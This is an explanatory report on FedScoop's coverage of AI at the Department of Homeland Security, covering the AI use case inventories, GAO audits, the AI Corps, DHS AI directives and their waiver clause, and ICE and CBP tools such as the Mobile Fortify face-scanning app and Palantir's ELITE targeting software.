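# FedScoop's coverage of AI at the Department of Homeland Security and in immigration enforcement

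## What must Homeland Security disclose about its AI, and how has FedScoop checked it?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses artificial intelligence in border control, immigration enforcement and airport security. Federal rules require it to publish a list of those uses every year, called the AI use case inventory. FedScoop, a Washington trade news site on government technology, has followed the inventory since 2023. Its reporters look for systems that DHS uses but has not listed, and they track whether riskier systems meet the safeguards the White House requires.

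Most of the coverage concerns four DHS agencies, which officials call components. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the borders and inspects arriving travellers, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for visas, asylum and citizenship. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), from the think tank New America, ranked DHS third in the civilian government for AI use, behind the departments of Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs.

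### The outlet and its reporters

FedScoop belongs to Scoop News Group, whose other sites cover defence, cybersecurity, state government and higher education. FedScoop describes its audience as leaders from the White House, federal agencies, universities and the technology industry, and claims more than 7.1 million "unique engagements" a month. Much of the group's funding comes from companies that want to reach those readers. It sells advertising, runs events and produces sponsored articles with clients. According to FedScoop's *Scoop News Group* page, a studio separate from the newsroom writes the sponsored articles.

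FedScoop also gives awards to people it reports on. Its FedScoop 50 awards honour figures in government technology, and its *Michael Boyce* page records that the head of the DHS AI Corps, a new team of technology specialists, won one in 2024. So the outlet has friendly ties to people it covers, though its 2023 stories on the inventory were unflattering to the department.

Rebecca Heilweil, then an investigative reporter at FedScoop, wrote the August 2023 stories on DHS and on the White House's handling of the inventories. Both are listed on FedScoop's *Rebecca Heilweil* page. She left for the magazine Fast Company in September 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer*). Madison Alder's subjects include the tracking of government AI, according to FedScoop's *Madison Alder* page. Lindsey Wilkinson now covers government IT with a focus on DHS and several other departments,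 according to FedScoop's *Lindsey Wilkinson* page.

### The duty to publish

The inventory began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. Section 5 of the order (Federal Register, 2020) requires each agency to list its current and planned uses of AI every year and publish the list within 120 days of completing it. Agencies must also check the listed systems against the order's principles, such as accuracy and respect for civil liberties, and fix or retire those that fall short.

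The order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. It also exempts AI used in national security systems, AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, and AI research and development. DHS as a whole is not exempt, but the order covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, and agencies publish "to the extent practicable", with protection for sensitive law enforcement information. This protection matters more at DHS than at almost any other agency because so much of what ICE and CBP do is law enforcement. Outsiders who noticed a gap in the early lists could not be sure whether it was a lawful omission or an oversight.

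Congress wrote the inventory into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*. The act directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' AI, to require inventories for five years. On a plain reading, that requirement lapses in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. The executive order has no end date, but a president can revoke it without Congress.

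OMB fills in the details with yearly instructions, which have grown stricter about what agencies may withhold. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion. They may withhold a use from the public only where the law allows it, such as under a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exemption, and if only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. They may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. Agencies may group 20 kinds of everyday use, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, in a collective list, but they must give any use they judge high-impact its own entry. Under these instructions, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, compared with 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

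The labels for risky AI systems have changed once, in April 2025. Under a March 2024 memo from the Biden White House, AI was rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and needed extra safeguards, if its output was a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights or safety. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that memo and kept the annual inventory. It merged the two labels into one, high-impact, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. AI is now high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety, as quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

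### How FedScoop checks a list

FedScoop's reporters start by comparing an agency's AI inventory with what the agency has already made public about its technology, such as announcements, reports and conference slides. In the summer of 2023 they did this for more than 20 of the largest agencies. *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* found that the inventories were inconsistent. TSA's part of the DHS inventory had a single entry, Airport Hotspot Throughput, an algorithm for assessing COVID-19 risk. It omitted TSA's facial recognition programme, which FedScoop called perhaps one of the agency's most controversial uses of machine learning. DHS did not answer a request for comment.

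Other agencies' inventories had similar gaps. The Small Business Administration reported no AI in an inventory dated May 2023, the same month it announced that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of the count had covered only internal operations. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory left out projects that had appeared in a 2022 presentation because they were still in development. The order excludes research and development but includes planned uses, and nobody had drawn a clear line between the two. A missing entry is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't by itself prove that an agency broke the rule.

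Reporters also check government web pages for changes. In November 2023 they compared the DHS page with a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found that several USCIS tools had been added within the past few days. They used a tool that tracks web page changes on the government-wide site AI.gov and found that the inventories of NASA and the federal personnel office had gone up only on the morning of 16 August 2023, as FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases* reported.

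The reporters then ask the agency about the gaps, and sometimes the agency changes the record in response. The Department of Transportation deleted an entry on air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code after FedScoop asked about it, and said it had listed the use in error. The National Archives did not announce that it would publish its inventory until reporters asked about the requirement. OMB told FedScoop that its staff were working with agencies to clarify the instructions and "address issues with reporting". The story's headline presents this as an admission of problems, and it was a mild one. The OMB spokesperson added that small agencies were taking part for the first time.

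This kind of checking catches systems that an agency has mentioned somewhere and then left off the list, but it misses tools that officials have never discussed in public. A law enforcement agency may have many such tools. John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, told FedScoop in August 2023 that agencies interpret the exemptions for themselves and that the public cannot test what they withhold as easily as it can with a FOIA request.

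### What changed on the DHS list in 2023

DHS revised its inventory repeatedly that year. In August, FedScoop reported that the department had added new uses and removed references to others without telling readers. Agencies had no standard procedure for removing an entry at the time, so a deletion could mean that the department had dropped a tool, that the tool had never been AI, or that someone preferred not to list it. Some of the removals may well have been honest corrections, since the department later acknowledged that its early lists had included technologies that were not AI and ideas that were never put into practice. OMB's instructions now partly address the problem by requiring an agency that stops using a listed system to show it as retired in the next inventory before dropping it.

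In the autumn the department added four more uses to its AI inventory, including facial comparison technology. Three of the four had been public knowledge for at least a year. DHS told FedScoop that it needs clearance before publishing sensitive uses. That reasonably explains why a law enforcement agency might be slow to reveal a tool for the first time, but it does much less to explain a year's delay in listing one that was already public. Ben Winters, a senior counsel at EPIC, called the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning", as quoted in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). Winters argued that inventories are only as useful as agencies' compliance with them, and hoped that OMB's coming rules would not broadly exempt such tools as national security matters.

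The USCIS additions followed in the same month. FedScoop's *Homeland Security updates AI inventory with multiple immigration-related use cases* described them as at least the third major update in recent months. One tool tags unlabelled pages in an application so that staff can find evidence faster, and another forecasts how many applications will arrive. A third entry was an updated fraud detection system that might use machine learning to prioritise investigations and spot duplicate work. The story introduces these as AI that USCIS uses "to adjudicate cases", which is too loose a description, since sorting pages and predicting workloads are not the same as deciding who gets a visa. The page-tagging tool had already appeared on an industry group's website. USCIS did not respond to several requests for comment.

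### The researchers and auditors who found the same thing

FedScoop's stories credit the researchers who found the problem first. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for inventories across 220 agencies in late 2022 and released their findings that December, months before FedScoop's review. To avoid blaming agencies that had no AI, the three Stanford researchers separately checked 49 agencies and sub-agencies whose AI use an earlier study had documented. Of those, 23 had published no inventory.

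The most telling omission the researchers found in DHS's list was CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which compares a live photograph of a traveller with images the government holds. Secrecy cannot have been the reason, because CBP had built a public website about the technology and published six privacy impact assessments for its biometric entry and exit checks. The researchers attributed the general failure mostly to agencies' lack of staff, expertise and clear instructions rather than to resistance, but said they had worked only from public material and could not rule out other explanations. FedScoop found that facial recognition used by TSA, another DHS component, was also missing from the list.

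Government auditors also found agencies' AI reporting incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined what agencies had reported for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given comprehensive information on every one. GAO could see more of these uses than reporters could. It counted about 888 that the agencies had made public, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. That would leave roughly a quarter unpublished.

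The GAO and FedScoop reviews checked for different problems, and the DHS inventory had both. GAO compared the entries with the official instructions and found blank fields, duplicates and items that were not AI. FedScoop looked for known systems that had no entry. GAO recommended that DHS bring its inventory into line with the instructions. DHS agreed and submitted its 2023 version in March 2024, but GAO found that gaps remained.

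A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered only DHS. It reported in February that the department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, and that officials had acknowledged to the auditors that one of them was not AI. DHS reviewed inventory entries, but nobody in that process confirmed that a listed tool was AI. In October 2024 the department gave that job to an inventory manager in each component.

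### The December 2024 inventory

Two months later DHS published a much longer list. It had 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before, which FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI* described as a major jump. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), a post by Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer and chief AI officer, gives the same figures. It also shows why the jump is a poor measure of growth. The 67 included ideas never put into practice and tools that were not AI. The 158 left those out and merged some near-duplicates, but added sensitive uses that DHS had previously kept off the list. The department's AI governance board had decided early in 2024 to disclose as many uses as possible, even where some details had to stay secret. FedScoop has since cautioned that some year-to-year changes in the inventories reflect only better reporting.

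Each inventory entry could now have up to 54 data fields, up from 17. The inventory still omitted some consequential software that didn't meet the definition of AI. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest, is not listed because Hysen concluded that it only applies rules written by people and does not learn from data.

Hysen labelled 39 uses as rights- or safety-impacting. The department was already running 29 of them and preparing the other 10. Of the 29 in operation, 14 involved recognising or capturing faces, a technology whose absence had stood out a year and a half earlier. FedScoop reported these totals but not another figure in the post. Hysen had ruled that a further 27 uses did not meet the definition, although they fell into categories that the White House presumed to be risky. One was CBP's network of autonomous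 surveillance towers, which he excluded because agents review every image alert before acting. Components proposed each label, the department's privacy and civil rights offices reviewed it, and Hysen made the final decision.

The deadline for meeting the safeguards had been 1 December 2024. By Hysen's account 24 of the 29 systems met them, and no system needed a waiver, the formal permission to skip a requirement. For the other five OMB extended the deadline, because DHS still lacked information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. The five were:

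- CBP Translate, a translation app for informal conversations with travellers
- Babel, which CBP uses to search social media and other open sources
- Fivecast ONYX, a second CBP tool for the same kind of search
- a passive body scanner that looks for concealed objects on pedestrians at CBP facilities
- a video analysis tool that picks out faces for ICE's criminal investigators

OMB gave all five until 1 December 2025. Hysen expected to finish well before then, and planned to stop using Fivecast ONYX during the year anyway because of a lack of money.

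## What became of the department's AI roadmap, AI Corps and internal rules?

DHS began writing rules for its own staff while it was still sorting out its early AI lists. A task force that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had created in April 2023 drafted one policy on AI in general and another on face recognition.

Policy Statement 139-06, from August 2023, was the broader and vaguer of the two. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the statement set conditions on how DHS components could acquire and use AI. It also barred staff from using AI to discriminate, though only briefly.

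Directive 026-11 followed in September with firmer rules on face recognition. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, officials could not use a face match as the sole basis for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action. The inclusion of civil enforcement matters at ICE because deportation is a civil process. US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. DHS had to limit the sharing of face data and could not use the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale" tracking. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* noted that human examiners had to review a possible match before anyone acted on it.

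The sole-basis rule is weaker than it sounds, because an officer with a face match can comply by having one other piece of evidence, however thin. Human review should catch more mistakes, but it is hard to do properly during a street stop. Biometric Update argued that a scan during a stop can settle someone's identity in practice, and so affect whether agents detain them, even if no arrest follows.

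The directive also required DHS to report on how well its systems performed, and the department published that report in January 2025. It covered eight priority uses of face recognition and face capture, and drew on direct tests, operating statistics and outside testing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. Where they could, the reviewers also checked whether results differed between demographic groups.

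### Do the face recognition rules still apply?

The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025, but DHS removed it shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS has marked its page about the directive as archived.

The department has not made clear whether the directive is still in force. A spokesperson called its removal from the website routine maintenance and denied that policy had changed, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. If so, the directive still binds every component. But when staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined TSA's face recognition for a May 2025 report, DHS could not confirm to them that the directive remained official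 policy. The board's staff recommended that the department either put it back online and affirm it, or issue something equivalent.

Illinois and Chicago have since gone further, alleging that DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. They make the claim in a lawsuit over immigration enforcement, including agents' use of a face-scanning phone app. The allegation could be true even though the web page stayed up until that date, because a page can remain online after the rule it describes is rescinded. No court has tested the allegation. In February 2026 the government told the court that it planned to seek dismissal, partly for lack of jurisdiction, and the case was still open in March, according to *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (Mustafa, 2026). A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction could leave unresolved whether DHS rescinded the directive.

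So the directive's status is unknown, and it may or may not bind ICE officers. Jeramie Scott, a senior counsel at EPIC, told Biometric Update that it was unclear whether DHS had any face recognition policy in effect. That is a critic's view, but DHS could easily have settled the question by telling the oversight board whether it had one.

### The roadmap and its three pilots

While the 2023 rules set limits, the AI roadmap of March 2024 was about finding uses for the technology. Its centrepiece was three trials of generative AI, the kind that produces text:

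- Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation arm, tried it for searching and summarising case material.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried it for helping communities draft hazard plans, which set out how they will reduce the damage from disasters such as floods.
- USCIS tried it for training officers to interview applicants.

None of the three trials let a model make decisions about people. The USCIS trial came closest to immigration casework, but its software was for practice.

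Much less is known about how well the projects worked. DHS completed the first phase in October 2024 and used the experience to write a generative AI playbook for other public bodies, issued in January 2025. The playbook is evidence that the department learned something about running such projects, but only weak evidence that investigators found more leads or that officers became better interviewers. Showing that would require a comparison with people who did the same work without the tools.

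### Fifty hires from 14,000 applications

In February 2024 the department announced plans to hire 50 specialists that year for an AI Corps, modelled on the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists who help agencies with their software. The recruits would work in the office of the chief information officer and advise on software engineering, machine learning and data science. Early priorities included intercepting fentanyl, combating online child sexual abuse and assessing disaster damage, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS names Michael Boyce to lead its AI Corps* (2024).

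Boyce, the Corps's first director, had been a refugee officer and had led innovation and design for the USCIS directorate that handles refugees and asylum. He had also worked at the Digital Service and, just before his appointment, on AI policy at OMB, according to FedScoop's *DHS picks OMB official to lead its new AI Corps*.

More than 14,000 people, many of them from large technology companies such as Meta and Google, applied for the AI Corps' 50 positions, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. By January 2025 the Corps had about 50 staff, and FedScoop reported that it was said to have been the largest dedicated AI team in the federal government at its height.

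Its best-known product was DHSChat, an internal chatbot for employees that the department promoted in December 2024. In a survey, users estimated that it saved them 30 minutes a day. This suggests that staff found the tool useful, and the gain would be big if it held across a large workforce. But people are not very good at estimating time they didn't spend, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work.

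The Corps began losing members within months of reaching full size. Boyce left in April 2025, and other members resigned. He said that nobody had been fired while he was there, but that doesn't cover what happened after he left. David Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer since August 2021 and by then also its chief AI officer, had his last official day on 25 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025).

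The Corps had probably disbanded by March 2026. FedScoop cited reports that it had and that DHS had reassigned the remaining members, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Disbanding the Corps would fit with wider staff losses at DHS. FedScoop found in federal workforce data that the department had lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months.

A remark by Chris Kraft, who led the Corps when he worked at DHS headquarters, also suggests that it is no longer active. Kraft is now chief information officer and chief AI officer of the Secret Service, another DHS component. Describing a new team there to FedScoop, he compared it to "what we had" at headquarters. His use of the past tense does not amount to official confirmation.

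### Is the Secret Service copying the model?

Kraft's new team is a deliberate, smaller copy. FedScoop reported that it would start with 10 specialists, who would move between projects and help the agency's IT teams with difficult problems. The Secret Service already uses AI to read licence plates and recognise faces. Kraft wants the team to improve those tools and expand the detection of counterfeit money.

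Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency* (2026) backs up the main point. It found that the programme "mirrors much of" what DHS attempted with the Corps, and says Kraft helped set up the Corps. However, both outlets relied mainly on interviews with Kraft, so their coverage establishes what he intends to do but doesn't independently show that the original model worked.

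The new team works inside the Secret Service, while the Corps worked from headquarters and came into each component as an outside group. Kraft told FedScoop that an internal team would be closer to the agency's work and could connect more easily with its investigators and protection staff. That makes sense for an agency of 8,000 people, but it keeps the expertise in one component, whereas ICE, CBP and USCIS could all call on the Corps.

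### Directive 139-08, first version

The rules lasted longer than the team. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, DHS replaced Policy Statement 139-06 with Directive 139-08, signed by Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management. The directive governs how components buy, test and operate AI and how they report incidents. Its most concrete part is a list of things staff may not do, which FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* set out:

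- rely on AI output alone to decide on a law enforcement or civil enforcement action, or to deny someone a government benefit
- use AI to make or support decisions through "unlawful or improper" consideration of traits such as race, religion, disability or emotional state, or of predictions about future behaviour
- improperly profile or target people on the same grounds
- carry out unlawful or improper monitoring of people that is systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale
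- share DHS data or AI output with third parties for uses that violate the law or government policy
- use AI in any other way that violates the law or government policy

Only the first of these rules is an unconditional ban. Most of the others forbid conduct that is already illegal or against policy, or that someone judges "improper". The fourth rule, for example, does not prohibit mass monitoring that the department's lawyers consider lawful and proper.

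The first ban matters for the face recognition dispute because it repeats the sole-basis rule from Directive 026-11 and applies it to all AI. A second document therefore already contained that protection when the older directive disappeared. FedScoop's list does not include the citizens' opt-out or the human review of face matches, so those protections are most at risk if DHS has rescinded the older directive.

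### The 2026 revision

A revised Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026, and DHS quietly released it in October. FedScoop posted both versions, and Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, found them mostly alike in scope and content. The revised directive keeps, with minimal changes, the ban on improper large-scale monitoring, which also covers improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour.

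The department removed or edited passages on promoting equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. Wilkinson described these changes as expected under the Trump administration. A smaller edit to the chief privacy officer's duties may matter more in practice. The 2025 version required the officer to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, while the new version only requires the officer to ensure that AI complies with them. A new tool can comply with every existing privacy rule and still leave people with less privacy, because the rules may not have anticipated it. The old wording gave the officer much stronger grounds to object to such a tool.

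Apart from waivers, the main addition is a requirement that DHS proactively share its custom-built code, models and related data within the department and with the rest of the government, in line with OMB's April 2025 memo. DHS must also release AI code as open-source software in a public repository. Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that this could be a real gain for transparency if the department follows through. But he worried that one component might take a model that privacy and civil rights staff reviewed for one mission and apply it to another, where the original review no longer fits. For example, a model built to flag suspicious cargo raises different questions once someone adapts it to flag people.

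### The power to waive any rule

The most disputed change is a new clause that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Bowman told Wilkinson that a rule that can be switched off like this is not a rule, and objected that the officer can grant waivers with no expiry date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public.

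A waiver under the clause must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". The chief AI officer therefore cannot use it to make illegal surveillance legal or to override OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI, which are government-wide policy. But the officer can still waive the rules DHS added itself, such as the ban on monitoring that is improper but not unlawful, and those rules are much of the reason for having a departmental directive.

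The condition also does not address Bowman's complaints over procedure. It limits what the officer may waive, but the officer decides whether a waiver stays within the limit. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, director of the Liberty and National Security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expected any competent chief AI officer to be able to write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies. A court or congressional committee might disagree, but it would first have to learn that the waiver existed.

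There is a case for some kind of waiver, because agencies face emergencies and a rule written for most systems may suit a particular one badly. But that argument supports narrow exceptions with an end date, and it is hard to see why it would require secrecy or a power to suspend the bans. On Wilkinson's account, the critics are right about the design of the clause. How much harm it does will depend on how it is used, and Wilkinson reported no case in which the officer had used it.

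An early test could be the $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026 for services that would let it monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, is subject to governance and reporting requirements. The spokesperson added that if the contractor uses such technology, ICE's information office "will assess" whether that use is consistent with the revised directive. The spokesperson did not mention waivers and described the assessment as still to come, though ICE had already awarded the contract.

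## Which AI tools do immigration and border officers use?

Most of the AI tools that ICE and CBP officers use either identify a person in front of them or help them find someone elsewhere. By May 2026, ICE had nearly 45 AI uses, almost a quarter of the DHS total, and had added more than half of them in the six months after July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). Some only help with office work, such as writing code. The ones that matter most to the public are face recognition and the software that ICE uses to choose where to send its agents.

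### Face matching at the airport

CBP built the Traveler Verification Service in 2017 for border crossings. It compares a traveller's live photograph with government pictures, such as passport and visa photos, and reports whether they match. If they don't, an officer checks the traveller's documents by hand.

CBP's traveller systems compare faces with photographs in two ways, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A one-to-one check tests whether the traveller is the person in a particular photograph. A one-to-many search looks for the traveller in a collection of photographs, so it can identify them. At a departure gate that collection can be small, because CBP knows from the airline's passenger list who is due to board.

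TSA later adopted the same service for PreCheck, its faster screening lane for passengers who have passed a background check. *Senators want TSA to scale back facial recognition at airports* describes the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in response to the wider spread of face scanning at TSA checkpoints. Under the bill, TSA would have to tell passengers clearly that they may refuse a scan, and could not treat them worse for refusing. It also could not store face data indefinitely or use the technology for mass surveillance. One of the bill's sponsors, the Republican John Kennedy, complained that TSA doesn't make it clear that travellers can already opt out. So although FedScoop presents the bill as giving them a right to refuse, its main effect on refusal would be to make an existing choice easier to use. The bill would not restrict what ICE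 and CBP do outside airports.

### Mobile Fortify

In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. Its article *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* drew on leaked emails, including one sent to everyone in the ICE division that handles deportations. An officer points an ICE-issued phone at someone's face or fingers, without a separate scanner, and the app sends the images to the CBP system that normally photographs people entering and leaving the country.

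DHS did not list the app until January 2026, when its new inventory showed that ICE and CBP had begun using it in May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) credited 404 Media with the original report. Without the leak, FedScoop would probably have missed the app in its usual checks of public material.

If the app finds a match, it shows the officer the person's biographical details and whether they have an order of removal, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) in 404 Media. The officer then decides what to do. The inventory was also the first official confirmation that the matching software comes from NEC, a Japanese technology company. ICE says it does not own or operate the underlying AI models. Biometric Update accepts this but argues that it matters less than DHS suggests, because ICE's scans still go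 into shared systems that also affect people's travel.

Estimates of the number of images behind the app vary widely. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported, based on federal records, that the government's biometric databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images. 404 Media has reported that the app uses 200 million. The two figures may well count different things, since the app might not search every image in the databases. Both count images rather than people, and someone who has renewed a passport or crossed the border several times can appear more than once.

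The size of the collection matters because every extra photograph is another chance for a false match. If, for example, the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search through 300 airline passengers would almost never produce a false match, but a search through 200 million photographs would produce about 200. Engineers can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match, but the system will then miss more of the people it should recognise. Lighting and camera angle are also harder to control in the street than at an airport desk.

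404 Media reported that the app misidentified one woman twice. Such errors would be less serious if officers treated a match as a lead to check, but ICE and CBP have claimed that the app's result should outweigh a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *New Legislation Would Rein In ICE’s Facial Recognition App*. Letting the app override a birth certificate seems to conflict with the department's own ban on relying on AI output alone.

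### Scans of citizens, teenagers and observers

Officers often use Mobile Fortify to find out whether someone is a US citizen, so they will inevitably scan some citizens. DHS keeps the biometric data it collects through the app for 15 years, including data from citizens, according to Biometric Update's summary of the Illinois and Chicago complaint.

*Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes footage of Border Patrol agents using facial recognition on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. The state's lawsuit alleges that agents scanned children who were US citizens, without consent or individual suspicion.

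Officers also used Mobile Fortify in Minnesota during Operation Metro Surge, the deployment of thousands of ICE and CBP agents there in early 2026. In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) call the technology integral to the campaign and argue that the harm falls unevenly by race. Measuring that difference would require records of whom officers scanned, how often the app was wrong and what happened next.

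ICE is also extending face scanning to local police. An internal DHS document that 404 Media obtained describes a second app, which ICE could give to more than a thousand local agencies. The app would search hundreds of millions of images to verify a person's immigration status. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told 404 Media that the plan would draw police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make. Two weeks after 404 Media's report, Anderson (2026) reported for NPR, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, that some forces already had access.

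### The lawsuits and the bills

The Illinois and Chicago lawsuit has failed for now. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged what it called a "Biometric Scanning Policy", along with roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of riot weapons. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November 2026 because the state and city had not shown that they had standing, the legal right to sue. Many of the agents had already left Illinois when the suit began in January, so the threat of future harm was too speculative, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

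The dismissal leaves open whether the face scans were legal. Ellis gave the plaintiffs until 1 February 2027 to file again and urged them to focus on policies that agents are enforcing at the time. Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026) also reports that the state can sue again. A new challenge to Mobile Fortify would therefore be much stronger if Illinois could show that agents were still scanning its residents.

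In a second case, EPIC and three US citizens sued in a federal court in California in July. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that DHS secretly adopted a policy of collecting records on people who protest against its agents or watch them at work. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent approached her and said he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs allege that DHS then retaliated, including by cancelling membership of schemes that speed travellers through airports.

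In the complaint, EPIC also explains how a photograph taken in the street could lead to that result. CBP assesses travellers and cargo with a large database called the Automated Targeting System. An officer can upload a picture of someone and search it against passport photographs and galleries of people whom officers have already marked as suspicious. CBP also checks the database continually for reasons to remove people from its trusted traveller schemes, even when they have no trip planned. EPIC cites DHS's own privacy assessments for the face search, so that claim is better supported than the alleged secret policy. EPIC still has to prove that the policy exists and that the three citizens lost their travel privileges because of it.

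Much of the case may depend on an exception in the Privacy Act of 1974. The act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to speech and assembly, unless the records are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. DHS could argue that identifying people who follow its agents falls within that exception. The plaintiffs say Congress never meant it to cover people who were only exercising their rights.

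Court records from a separate lawsuit by ICE observers in Maine lend some support to EPIC's account of how the data moves. They show that ICE's records on a person can feed into CBP's border screening, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026).

Six Democrats in Congress have proposed limiting Mobile Fortify to ports of entry. Their proposal would also require DHS to delete the app's photographs of US citizens, and would effectively end the version for local police. Unlike the airport bill, it had no Republicans among its first backers, so it is less likely to pass. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

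### ELITE, Palantir's tool for finding people

ICE's Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE, helps its deportation officers decide where to look for people. Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, supplies the tool. 404 Media first reported on ELITE in January 2026, about two weeks before it appeared in the DHS inventory.

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes an app that fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The article is based on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony, which are good evidence of what the app does.

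The inventory entry for ELITE describes generative AI that helps officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS says the output is limited to "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and on that basis it ruled that ELITE was not high-impact.

Both accounts could be accurate. DHS may have described only the component that uses generative AI, while 404 Media described the whole product. For example, the language model might extract someone's address from a warrant, and the product might then plot it on the map. But someone who read only the inventory would not learn that the addresses help ICE choose neighbourhoods to raid. An extraction error could also send officers to the wrong address.

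Matthew Elliston, an assistant director of ICE, said at an industry event in May 2026 that when the agency's Palantir "targeting system" identifies a location of interest, agents leave with somebody in handcuffs 80% of the time. He put the figure for ICE's earlier home-built system at about 30%. FedScoop's report of the talk doesn't name ELITE, though the description fits. Elliston also said that Palantir gives ICE leads and does not tell it whom to arrest.

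If the figure is right, it is a big improvement from ICE's point of view, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. The "somebody in handcuffs" may not be the person the officers came for, and an arrest can be a mistake. At an address where many immigrants live, officers might arrest someone even when the lead was wrong. A more useful measure would be how often officers found the named person at the predicted address.

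### Sorting tips and scoring people

ICE also uses Palantir software to process tips. The software uses commercially available large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to review and categorise incoming reports, so ICE staff spend less time reading. The companies behind the models did not train them on ICE's data, according to the inventory entry that FedScoop reported. Tips are unverified accusations, and may come from rivals or angry neighbours. Sorting them can help staff reach urgent reports sooner, but cannot establish whether they are true.

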